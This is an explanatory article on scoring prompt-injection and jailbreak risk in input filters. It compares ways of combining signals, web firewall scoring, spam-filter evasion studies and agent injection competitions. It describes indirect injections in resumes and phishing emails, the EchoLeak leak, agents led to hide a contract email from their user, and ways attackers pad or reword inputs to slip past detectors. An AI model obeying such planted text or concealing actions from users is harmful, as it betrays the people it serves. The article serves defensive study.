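# Is counting attack signals a sound way to score the risk of an adversarial input?

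## What does it mean to score an input by counting attack signals?

An input filter is a program that inspects text before a language model acts on it, then passes, flags or blocks the text. Many filters search for signals, which are features that their designers treat as signs of an attack, such as a known phrase, an odd character encoding or an alarm from a trained detector. The filter computes a risk score from these signals and acts when the score reaches a threshold. A score is count-based if it rises with the number of signals, whether or not they all have the same weight. Some website firewalls score requests in the same way.

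### What a language model agent reads

A language model receives text from several sources as a single input. The application's developer writes the system prompt, which gives standing instructions that describe the model's job. The user adds a request. The application may then fetch emails, documents or web pages and add them to the same input. In an agent, software also repeatedly passes the model's output to tools, such as programs that search, send mail or run code, and returns the results to the model as text.

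The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, appeared in late 2024. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reports that a survey in mid-2025 counted 1,899 open-source MCP servers. An agent that uses the protocol reads each tool's description, parameter list and results, so whoever writes a tool can add text to the model's input.

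Nothing in this arrangement forces the model to treat one passage as an instruction and another as data. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command, and programmers solved it with queries that keep user input separate from commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no equivalent. He concluded that a complete fix may never come, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far.

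Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an injection direct when the attacker is the system's user, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the system will read later. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a resume, hoping that an automated screener will obey it, is using indirect injection. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) cites a measurement of about 200,000 real resumes, around one percent of which contained hidden injections.

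*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. One message contained a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox, which could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. The message came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

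A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. The harm is in the answer itself, whereas an injection usually turns a system against its owner or user. The categories overlap because an attacker can inject a jailbreak. Many filters use one list of signals to look for both. A technique is a way of constructing an attack. A compositional attack combines several techniques in one text, or splits a harmful aim into parts that look harmless alone.

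### How an input filter works

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. The filter compares an incoming prompt with a set of risk indicators and assigns a threat score based on keywords, patterns and the structure of the text. If the score exceeds the threshold, the filter blocks the prompt or removes the suspicious parts before the text reaches the model. Many of the patterns are regular expressions, formulas that each match a family of phrases. The method is fast, and one set of rules for MCP traffic took a median of 0.63 milliseconds per text on a laptop.

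An attacker can also evade a count of known signals by rewording the input. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. Jaiswal and colleagues tested five lightweight defences against 74 elaborate jailbreak prompts per model, and input filtering was the weakest. With filtering in place, about 42 percent of the prompts still succeeded against Llama 3.2, a small model with three billion parameters.

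Two numbers describe a filter's performance. Recall is the share of attacks that it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. A filter that flags 80 of 100 attacks and 5 of 100 harmless texts has a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If a higher score means a more suspicious input, lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so the designer has to choose how many more false alarms to accept for each additional attack caught.

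Both measures give every attack equal weight. Failing to detect an attempt to make a chatbot swear lowers recall as much as failing to detect an attempt to send a customer database to a stranger.

### Likelihood and severity

Security practice has long treated risk as having more than one part. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which covers information systems in general, describes risk as typically a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs. It divides that likelihood into the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack, once started, causes harm of any size.

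Applied to a single input, the scheme yields three quantities: the likelihood that the input is an attack, the likelihood that the attack works, and its severity, meaning how much harm follows if it does. NIST prescribes no formula for combining them, but the simplest is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm:

expected harm = P(attack) × P(works, given an attack) × severity

Suppose a clumsy message is 90 percent likely to be an attack, would work one time in 100 and would do 10 units of harm. Its expected harm is 0.09 units. A quieter message is only 20 percent likely to be an attack, but would work one time in four and do 10,000 units of harm, so its expected harm is 500 units. A filter that ranks messages by how likely they are to be attacks puts the clumsy message first.

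The three quantities also depend on different facts. The wording and origin of a text bear on whether it is an attack. Whether the attack works depends heavily on the model and its other defences. Researchers estimate that likelihood with an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Severity depends on the capability at stake, meaning the action, tool, data or knowledge that the input tries to make the system use or release. David C puts the potential impact of an injection at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the system's tools. An email that asks for a change to a supplier's bank details is a nuisance if the assistant can only write summaries. If the assistant can pay invoices, the same email, with the same signals, could cost the company a great deal of money.

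An input that looks more like an attack can even be less likely to succeed as one. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examined harmfulness scores taken from inside a language model and found that they ranked successful jailbreaks below failed ones. Blocking by such a score still removed about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking when both blocked the same number of harmless prompts, but many of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. A different score, trained on the outcomes of attacks, cut the rate of harm among admitted prompts to 6.2 percent, compared with 26 to 27 percent for the prompt flag of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta.

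Product terms do not always distinguish the likelihood of an attack from the harm it could do. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, HIGH is a grade of confidence, though a reader might take it for a grade of harm. A statement classified as hateful with HIGH confidence is very likely to be hateful, but it may be mildly or extremely so. Barach gives each suspicious finding in a resume a "severity weight", but uses the total to decide whether the document is "malicious", not how much damage it could do. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) is more explicit and defines a detector's score as its estimated probability of attack.

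### Five ways to combine signals

Suppose a filter finds n signals in a text, each with a weight between 0 and 1, written w₁ to wₙ. The crudest score is the raw count, n, regardless of the weights.

A weighted sum adds the weights and usually caps the total at 1, so the score is min(1, w₁ + … + wₙ). open-mcp-guardrails, an open-source package for MCP, triggers when the total weight of the matched patterns exceeds a threshold. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) scores each message with a capped sum before combining the messages in a conversation.

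An average divides the sum by the number of signals. *Research on Security Enhancement Methods* (2026), which concerns medical agents, averages three features of a text: how often abnormal commands occur, how far the text tampers with the model's role, and how unreasonable its control statements are. The system classifies the text as an injection when the average reaches a threshold.

Taking the maximum keeps only the largest weight. ai-tool-guard's *Injection Detection*, the documentation for a library that checks what an agent passes to its tools, states that the detector does not sum weights. If the heaviest matching pattern has weight 0.9, the input scores 0.9 however many others match. The default threshold is 0.5.

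The rule called noisy-OR is one minus the product of one minus each weight:

score = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…(1 − wₙ)

If each weight is read as the chance that its signal points to a real attack, and the signals are independent, the formula gives the chance that at least one of them does. Every additional signal raises the score, but by less as the score nears 1, and no cap is necessary.

Barach uses a damped variant of noisy-OR. The strongest finding counts in full, and each later one adds half its weight times the gap between the current score and 1. Documents that score 0.70 or higher count as malicious, and those from 0.30 up to 0.70 count as suspicious.

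The choice of rule can determine what happens to an input. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. Input A contains three weak signals, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and input B contains one stronger signal, with a weight of 0.6.

| Rule | Input A | Input B | Blocked at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| Average of the signals found | 0.27 | 0.60 | neither |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.60 | neither |
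| Noisy-OR | 0.61 | 0.60 | neither |
| Barach's damped rule | 0.46 | 0.60 | neither |

Every row uses the same evidence, but only the sum blocks an input, A. The raw count is 3 for A and 1 for B, so it needs a threshold on its own scale, and a threshold of two signals would also block only A. Noisy-OR scores the two inputs almost equally, while the maximum, the average and the damped rule all score B well above A.

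The sum is higher than noisy-OR because it counts the overlap between signals twice. Two signals weighted 0.3 each add up to 0.6, but noisy-OR gives 0.51 because it subtracts the 0.09 chance that both point to an attack. When the weights are very small, the two rules give nearly the same score.

The average can also fall when the filter finds more evidence of an attack. If it finds a further signal of 0.1 in input B, the average drops from 0.60 to 0.35. The medical system avoids this by always dividing by three, whether or not a feature is present, which makes its score a scaled-down sum. As a result, a text with one feature at full strength and none of the others scores only 0.33.

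The rules also differ in how quickly weak signals add up. If each signal has a weight of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7, the sum crosses the threshold at the third signal, noisy-OR at the fourth and the damped rule at the seventh. The maximum never crosses it. Barach designed the damping so that weak signals alone could not push a document to the top of the scale, reasoning that a false accusation harms a real applicant. In this example, damping slows the score's rise considerably but does not stop it from crossing the threshold.

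Some filters mix the rules. The open-source detector prompt-shield takes the highest detector score and adds a bonus for further alarms, with a threshold of 0.7 for the full scan. Its developer, Munirathinam (2026), criticises this scheme in *Beyond Pattern Matching* for ignoring how reliable each detector is and for counting correlated signals twice. The paper proposes weighting each detector by its past accuracy instead.

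### Scoring rules in use

Working filters can be more complicated than the formulas. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built a layered filter for MCP, named CASCADE, and then audited it decision by decision. Its rule engine first undoes common disguises, such as look-alike letters and encoded text, and produces four versions of each input. It tests these against 93 regular expressions in seven categories, and a further 50 signal terms contribute to a contextual score. A separate step labels the injection mode as direct, indirect, hybrid or none, and discounts weak signals when the text contains words typical of ordinary work, such as "debug" or "explain". The engine flags the input if it finds any injection mode or if the risk score exceeds 50 out of 100, so a text with a low score can still be flagged.

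On a test set of 5,000 texts, the rule engine flagged 2,124 of 3,479 attacks and 92 of 1,521 harmless texts, a recall of 61.05 percent and a false-positive rate of 6.05 percent. The audit also found that the complete filter ran a different rule module instead of this engine, and that module by itself would have flagged 52.66 percent of the harmless texts. Later stages, which compare each text with stored examples and then assign a final status, lowered the false-positive rate to 11.70 percent and raised recall to 94.77 percent.

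Those last two figures depend on what "flag" means. The complete filter can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person, and it referred 68.5 percent of the texts. If only blocks count as flags, the false-positive rate falls to 1.51 percent and recall to 0.80 percent.

The test set also makes the filter look better than it is. About two thirds of the texts were in one of five fixed wrappers that imitate a tool call, and the wrapper alone showed whether the content was an attack. Putting the same texts into wrappers raised detection from 86.0 to 98.0 percent and cut false positives from 21.2 to 3.2 percent. The developers had also used this corpus while building the filter, so results on new traffic could well be worse.

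llm-kernel, an open-source library for building AI applications in the programming language Rust, has a much simpler score. Thirteen rules in five categories carry weights from 0.3 to 0.5, and the library adds the weights of all the rules that match, up to a maximum of 1. Two matches with a weight of 0.5 are enough to reach that maximum. A beginner who pastes in one command that deletes a database table and another that deletes a folder, and asks what they do, gets the highest possible score. The maintainers have dealt with some cases of this kind: they removed rules for two common programming functions because the names turn up so often in legitimate questions. Their notes call the detector a coarse lexical heuristic that a determined adversary "trivially evades", and tell developers to combine it with checks on the model's output and with sandboxing, which confines what the software can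 do. They say it should serve "never as a security boundary on its own".

Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, presents its score as a likelihood. In its *Prompt injection detection* documentation, a score from 1 to 19 means a high likelihood of prompt injection, 20 to 49 a moderate one, and 50 to 99 a low one. The documentation gives no percentages for these bands and explains "high likelihood" as a strong resemblance to known injection patterns. It recommends blocking scores below 30 for most applications. Blocking everything below 50 stops more attacks but also more legitimate prompts, while blocking only below 20 stops fewer of both. Operators first log the prompts that would trigger a rule, check them for mistakes and then adjust the threshold.

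A Cloudflare score of 10 therefore indicates what the input resembles, not whether the model would comply or what the attacker would gain. Operators can account for some of this by combining conditions. One sample rule blocks a prompt only if it scores below 40 and also contains personal data, and another applies to a single address within an application. An operator could use such rules to set a stricter threshold for the part of a service that moves money than for the part that answers questions about opening hours.

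## When is adding up signals justified?

Website firewalls added up signals before prompt filters existed. Many use the Core Rule Set, a free collection of detection rules from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP). Each rule describes one pattern that can appear in a web request. A firewall program such as ModSecurity checks each request against the rules and adds up points for the matches.

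### Points in a web firewall

According to *Anomaly Scoring*, a page of the OWASP CRS manual, a match adds 5 points if the rule is critical, 4 if it marks an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. The recommended threshold for requests is 5, so one critical match is enough to block a request. Most of the attacks that the rules detect carry 5 points, so adding rarely matters at this setting. It matters only for lesser violations, such as a warning and a notice that together reach 5. Two notices total 4, so a request with only those passes. Once a request reaches the threshold, the firewall treats it the same whether it has 5 points or 20.

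An attack's total score depends partly on how many rules people have written for that type of attack. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, the attack on databases through web forms, and a real one can easily score 15 or 20 points. A rare attack on a web protocol may have only one rule and score 5, so any threshold above 5 would let it through. OWASP CRS therefore accepts higher thresholds only temporarily, while an operator is removing false alarms, and it names Cloudflare as a company whose default "will result in bypasses".

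Cloudflare's *Concepts* lists three thresholds for its version of the rules, 25, 40 and 60, with 40 as the default. In this firewall, which is separate from Cloudflare's prompt injection detector, a high score is suspicious. Cloudflare uses the same scale of points per match, so a difference in scale doesn't make the criticism unfair. In Cloudflare's *OWASP evaluation example*, four critical matches add 5 points each and two other matches add 3 each, for a total of 26. The firewall acts on this request at a threshold of 25 but ignores it at the default of 40, which takes at least eight critical matches to reach. The example also turns on three of the four groups of rules, which are called paranoia levels and run from least to most aggressive. Cloudflare turns on only the first group by default, and the same request would then score 5.

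So the criticism holds for this score, though not necessarily for Cloudflare's protection as a whole. Cloudflare also offers separate rules that match the signatures of known attacks, and a machine-learning score designed to detect variations on them. Cloudflare also warns that with a low threshold of 25, ordinary file uploads may trigger the firewall.

*ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris et al., 2024) measured how well the standard points work by running the SQL injection rules on 10,000 samples, half of them attacks. It compared settings at the threshold where the firewall flagged 1 percent of the harmless samples. The 20 rules of the first paranoia level caught 92.5 percent of the attacks, 51 rules caught 75.5 percent, and all 60 caught 68.6 percent. The additional rules also matched harmless requests, so the threshold had to rise to keep false alarms at 1 percent, and attacks that matched few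 rules then fell below it.

The researchers next kept the rules but used learning algorithms to set each rule's weight. Logistic regression, which still computes a weighted sum, caught 99.35 percent of the attacks with every rule switched on. A random forest, which can respond to any combination of rules instead of adding them, caught 99.45 percent. Adding up matches therefore made almost no difference to detection in this test, and the original score did poorly because of its fixed points. One version of the regression gave 18 rules a weight of zero. Rules can also get negative weights, meaning that a match makes an attack less likely. However, the training and test samples came from the same collection, and a website with different traffic would need its own weights.

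### Why independent evidence adds up

A sum can do this well because, under one condition, adding is exactly what probability theory requires. The relevant property of a signal is its likelihood ratio (LR), which is how often the signal appears in attacks divided by how often it appears in harmless inputs. A signal found in 40 percent of attacks and 2 percent of harmless inputs has a ratio of 20. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an input is an attack:

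odds after the signals = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The condition is that the signals are independent given the class. Among attacks, finding one signal must not change the chance of finding another, and the same must hold among harmless inputs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds after = log odds before + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

The correct weight of a signal is therefore the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A missing signal is evidence too, usually slight evidence that the input is harmless. A filter can allow for this without listing everything it failed to find. If a signal appears in a share p of attacks and a share q of harmless inputs, the filter gives each match the weight

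w = log(p / q) − log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

and moves the score of a text with no signals at all, which is a constant, into the threshold. What remains is a plain weighted sum over the signals present, as in the Core Rule Set, except that the weights come from measured frequencies.

Spam filters worked this way for years, using a method called naive Bayes, which is "naive" because it assumes the signals are independent. It was the standard method for filtering spam when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied how spammers could defeat it.

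Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter checks for two signals, each with a ratio of 20 as above. Among a million inputs there are 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless texts. The first signal appears in 400 of the attacks and 19,980 of the harmless texts, so an input that contains it is an attack only about 2 percent of the time. If the signals are independent, both appear in 160 attacks and about 400 harmless texts, and the probability of attack rises to 29 percent. A third independent signal of the same strength would raise it to 89 percent. The best argument for counting signals is therefore that several can be strong evidence together even when each is unconvincing on its own.

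Now suppose the second signal always accompanies the first, perhaps because two rules match the same phrase. The inputs with both signals are the same 400 attacks and 19,980 harmless texts as before, so the probability of attack stays at 2 percent. A filter that adds both weights still gives 29 percent, almost fifteen times the actual probability.

Dependence can also make the sum too low. If two features each appear in 40 percent of attacks and 20 percent of harmless texts, each has a ratio of 2, and a filter that assumes independence gives the pair a ratio of 4. But if the features appear together in 30 percent of attacks and only 1 percent of harmless texts, the pair's true ratio is 30. A sum of separate weights cannot represent this, so the designer has to add the combination as a separate signal.

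### Signals that repeat each other

Real detectors fall between full independence and full repetition. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap among gates that check an agent's proposed actions before it takes them. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One gate consisted of 174 pattern-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

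Two judges that each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions missed 5.2 percent of them together, when independent judges would have missed 1.1 percent. Once one judge had let an action through, the other did the same about half the time. The rules combined much better with a judge. They missed 13.4 percent alone, but together with a judge that missed 10.5 percent they missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected of independent gates. (These figures treat a referral to a human reviewer as a catch.)

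Yang's data cannot establish that language models share blind spots that pattern-matching lacks, because some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise. Such difficulty accounted for between 32 and 62 percent of the overlap between judges, depending on the estimation method.

The same experiment shows why a detector's accuracy is a poor guide to its weight. Additional rules for cloud services cut the rule gate's misses by a fifth, but any group of three judges would already have caught every dangerous action they newly blocked. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86 percent of dangerous actions when used alone, still caught a few that such groups let through. A signal's weight in a sum should depend on the evidence it adds to the signals already there. Weighting each gate by its own accuracy would give the cloud rules credit for catching actions that the judges already catch.

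In Yang's test, the rules missed 52.9 percent of a set of actions from a field they did not target, and nobody was trying to get past the gates. Attackers who do try may find inputs that defeat several defences at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven jailbreak defences on two older open models and found no evidence that any pair of the defences failed independently.

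Designers can limit double counting by fitting all the weights together, as logistic regression does, so that rules that match the same inputs split the weight or drop to zero. They can also group overlapping rules and count each group once. Both approaches require a record of which signals occur together in real traffic, which filters with hand-assigned weights usually lack.

### Many weak signs or one strong one

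The likelihood sum also assumes that the designer knows how often each signal appears in attacks. Nobody knows this for a new kind of attack, but harmless text is usually plentiful. Statisticians have methods for such cases based on p-values. A signal's p-value is the probability that a harmless input would produce a signal at least as strong, so a detector score that only one harmless text in 100 reaches has a p-value of 0.01.

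Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, compare six ways to merge the p-values of n independent tests into one. Fisher's method is a sum. It adds the logarithms:

F = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

For a harmless input, F follows a known curve, the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, from which one reads off the combined p-value. Tippett's method, the counterpart of taking the maximum, uses only the smallest p-value and ignores the rest:

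combined p-value = 1 − (1 − smallest p)ⁿ

The exponent corrects for chance, since the more detectors a filter runs, the more often one of them will raise a strong false alarm. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) traces the matching cutoff to Tippett's work of 1931. To keep the false-positive rate at 5 percent with ten independent detectors, a filter can flag an input only when at least one detector's p-value is about 0.005 or lower. A filter that takes the maximum signal instead of adding signals up will therefore raise more false alarms as its developers add patterns, if its threshold stays the same.

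Two examples with ten detectors show how far the methods can disagree.

| p-values of the ten detectors | Fisher (sum) | Tippett (smallest only) |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.0001, nine at 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| All ten at 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.65 |

In the first example, one detector gives an alarm that harmless text would cause once in 10,000 times, and the other nine find nothing unusual. Tippett's method treats this as strong evidence. In Fisher's method, the nine uninformative results dilute the alarm, and a filter with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would let the input pass. In the second example, every detector returns a mildly suspicious result. None of these results is remarkable by itself, and the smallest of ten p-values is 0.1 or less for 65 percent of harmless inputs. But harmless inputs very rarely produce mildly suspicious results from all ten detectors at once, and only the sum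 detects this.

A sum is therefore the better rule for attacks that leave many faint traces, and a maximum for attacks that leave one clear trace. But a single result can also produce a low combined p-value under Fisher's method if it is extreme enough. If the one alarm in the first example had been a one-in-a-million event, the combined p-value would have been about 0.005.

Theory supports the same division. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) cites a 1973 proof that Fisher's method is, by one measure of efficiency, the best possible as evidence accumulates. It treats weak signals scattered among many tests with no signal as a separate problem. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows that a related test, which adds up squared effects, is close to optimal under some conditions as long as the number of real effects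 is at least around the square root of the number of candidates. With 10,000 possible signals, that means about 100 present at once. With somewhat fewer, neither the sum nor a search for one extreme result is reliable, and the paper recommends higher criticism, which checks whether there are more small p-values than chance would produce.

These results do not make the maximum a safe default for sparse attacks. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy found that Tippett's method is optimal only if the tests depend on one another in a peculiar way, and they consider it very difficult to justify in practice. They also cite a 1954 theorem that every combining rule that never treats stronger evidence as weaker is best against some alternative. No rule is best in general, so a designer has to know what the attacks look like before choosing one.

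The choice between adding scores and taking the highest also arises within a single long document. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state at each token to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some earlier probes averaged over all the tokens, so a short harmful passage in a long text had little effect on the score. If 50 tokens score 0.9 and the other 9,950 score 0.05, the average is 0.054, barely different from that of a harmless document. MultiMax, one of the new designs, scores tokens in several channels. It takes the highest token score in each channel, which makes sense because the harmful part may be short, then adds these maxima, which makes sense because each channel may pick up something different. On long inputs, MultiMax was more accurate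 than probes that average.

### When the attacker chooses the signals

Likelihood ratios and p-values describe a fixed population of inputs, but attackers can change their inputs in response to the filter. They can leave out features that the filter looks for, which lowers the score under any of these rules, and they can surround an attack with harmless text.

If one paragraph scores 0.9 and an attacker pads the input with nine paragraphs that score zero, the average falls to 0.09, while the sum and the maximum stay at 0.9. Adding text can never lower a sum whose weights are all positive, which is an advantage of the simple scores that most input filters use.

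The statistically correct sum does not have this advantage. It gives negative weights to features that are more common in harmless text, which prevents many false alarms on legitimate inputs. But an attacker can add such features with almost no effort to lower the score.

Spam filters had this problem two decades ago. In a test by Dalvi and colleagues, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When they simulated a spammer who knew the filter's weights and could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408.

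The researchers also built a filter that predicted how such a spammer would alter each message and used that to classify it. It missed 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms. But the filter had to know what changes the spammer could make and how much effort each would take. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic and tested spammers who knew less. Their filters had learned from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A spammer without access to the filters could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages needed only 30. Adding random dictionary words backfired, probably because so much spam already contained them.

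Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum-entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. In ordinary use, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam. But it was easier to defeat with test messages, because it gave some words very large negative weights. Nine well-chosen words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. Retraining on the altered spam restored both filters to roughly their original performance. Lowd and Meek knew of no remedy other than frequent retraining, and hoped that filters could learn faster than spammers found new words.

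Web firewall scores with no negative weights have the same weakness. In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023) used a program that repeatedly altered SQL injections, keeping the attacks working and retaining changes that lowered the firewall's score. With the rules' standard points and a 1 percent false alarm rate, the altered attacks cut detection from 92.8 to 59.5 percent for the first group of rules. Switching on every rule did not make the firewall harder to evade, as detection then fell from 75.7 to 30.9 percent.

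Learned weights helped, most of all when their size was limited. On the same data, a logistic regression using all the rules fell from 99.5 to 88.9 percent under attack, while a model with limited weights fell only from 99.5 to 98.3 percent. If an attacker can switch at most k rules on or off, the score moves by at most k times the largest weight, so when every weight is small, the attacker has to suppress many rules. Here the presence of an adversary strengthens the case for adding up many modest signals, provided that the attacker cannot easily remove them all at once.

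That proviso matters because the result was weaker on a second dataset. There, the model with limited weights fell from 82.6 to 58.7 percent with all the rules, and recovered to 81.8 percent only after the researchers trained it on altered attacks. Limited weights also bring back the problem with rare attacks that OWASP CRS describes. If no single rule can push a request over the threshold, an attack that matches only one rule will pass.

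### The costs belong in the threshold

A filter's sum is a sound estimate of the probability that an input is an attack if its weights come from good data, its signals are independent or the weights allow for the overlap, and it retrains faster than attackers adapt. Whether to block the input also depends on how much harm would come from blocking a legitimate input or letting an attack through.

In spam-filtering experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, a correct decision earned 1 point, a missed spam message lost 1, and a blocked legitimate message lost 10, 100 or 1,000. The best policy is to block a message when the odds that it is spam exceed a ratio of these values. If the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 10, the odds must exceed 5.5, a probability of 85 percent. If it is 1,000, the probability must exceed 99.8 percent. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 increased the number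 of missed spam messages from 94 to 165, out of 481. The formula for the evidence in a message stayed the same, and only the threshold depended on the point values.

One threshold is good enough for spam if every unwanted message does about the same small amount of harm. Inputs to an agent vary far more. Let C be the cost of blocking a harmless input, and L the loss to expect from an attack that gets past the filter, which is the chance that it works multiplied by its severity. Blocking is the better choice when

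odds of attack > C / L

so the threshold has to fall as the possible loss grows.

Adding up points cannot supply L, even when the points are meant to reflect harm. Floris and colleagues explain that experts assign points to each rule in the Core Rule Set according to the potential impact of the attack it targets. If three critical rules match one SQL injection, the request scores 15 instead of 5, but the injection does no more damage than if one rule had matched.

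In the earlier example with two signals, an input with both has a 29 percent chance of being an attack if the signals are independent, and the filter should block it if L is more than about 2.5 times C. An input with only one signal has a 2 percent chance, and the filter should block it if L is more than about 50 times C. If the first input could only spoil a summary and the second could trigger a bank transfer, the filter may have to block the second even though it has fewer signals.

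## Can one injection succeed while showing few signals or none?

If an input with few signals can do more damage than one with many, it matters how few signals a successful attack can show. Three claims about this are easy to confuse. The first is that an attacker needs to plant only one passage of text, and the second is that the passage needs only one technique. The third, and strongest, is that an attack can succeed even when the filter finds no signals in it.

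None of these claims implies the others. One paragraph in one email can combine five techniques and match a dozen rules. A single well-known technique can also score highly if many rules describe it. An elaborate attack scores zero if nobody has written a rule for any of its parts. Only the absence of known signals directly defeats a count-based score. Using fewer passages and techniques helps an attack less directly, by giving the filter fewer chances to find something.

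### One passage can be enough

The best evidence about single passages comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them, or about 3 percent, succeeded.

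In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary job and the attacker could write in only one place. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. The agent has a single turn, in which it can call several tools. The attacker's goal is to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

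Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini in all 37. Attacks succeeded in 4.8 percent of attempts against agents that used text-based tools, 3.1 percent against those that operated a graphical interface, and 2.5 percent against coding agents.

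For each model, the number of successes grew nearly in proportion to the number of attempts. The attackers did not run out of working ideas during the competition, even against the most robust models. At a constant success rate of 0.5 percent, an attacker needs 200 attempts on average for one success and has a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. At 8.5 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 59 percent. These estimates assume that attempts are independent, which is only roughly right because a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results and people reused what had worked.

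The same text also did not work every time. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, the attacks worked again at least half the time. An attack's chance of working on another model depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against the other models, depending on the model, while none of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

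Unlike most real attackers, these attackers saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. The attackers' information supports that description, but a more skilled attacker can succeed more often. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red, an automated attacker, against GPT-5.1 in its own copy of the competition, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people.

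One passage can also be enough outside a contest. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that one email could lead Copilot to leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Their demonstration does not show how often criminals do the same. In an article on Google's layered defences, The Hacker News (2025) listed one measure that prevents flaws like EchoLeak and another that asks the user to confirm risky actions. A confirmation step can stop an attack even if the injected text looks harmless.

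The competition provides no evidence about how many signals a successful attack shows. Its participants had to beat the models, and nobody scored whether an input filter would have flagged their texts. Some of the 8,648 successful attacks may have been full of suspicious phrases.

### Newer models and attempt budgets

The models in the competition date from 2025, and developers have since reported lower attack success rates for their newer models. These rates are hard to compare without knowing how many attempts each one covers. VentureBeat gave an example from Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8 percent for a single attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

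If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The lower observed rate suggests that some attacks or scenarios were much harder than others, so the chance of success over many attempts can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone. Repetition still raised the success rate more than fourfold.

Anthropic's next models did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Opus 5, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

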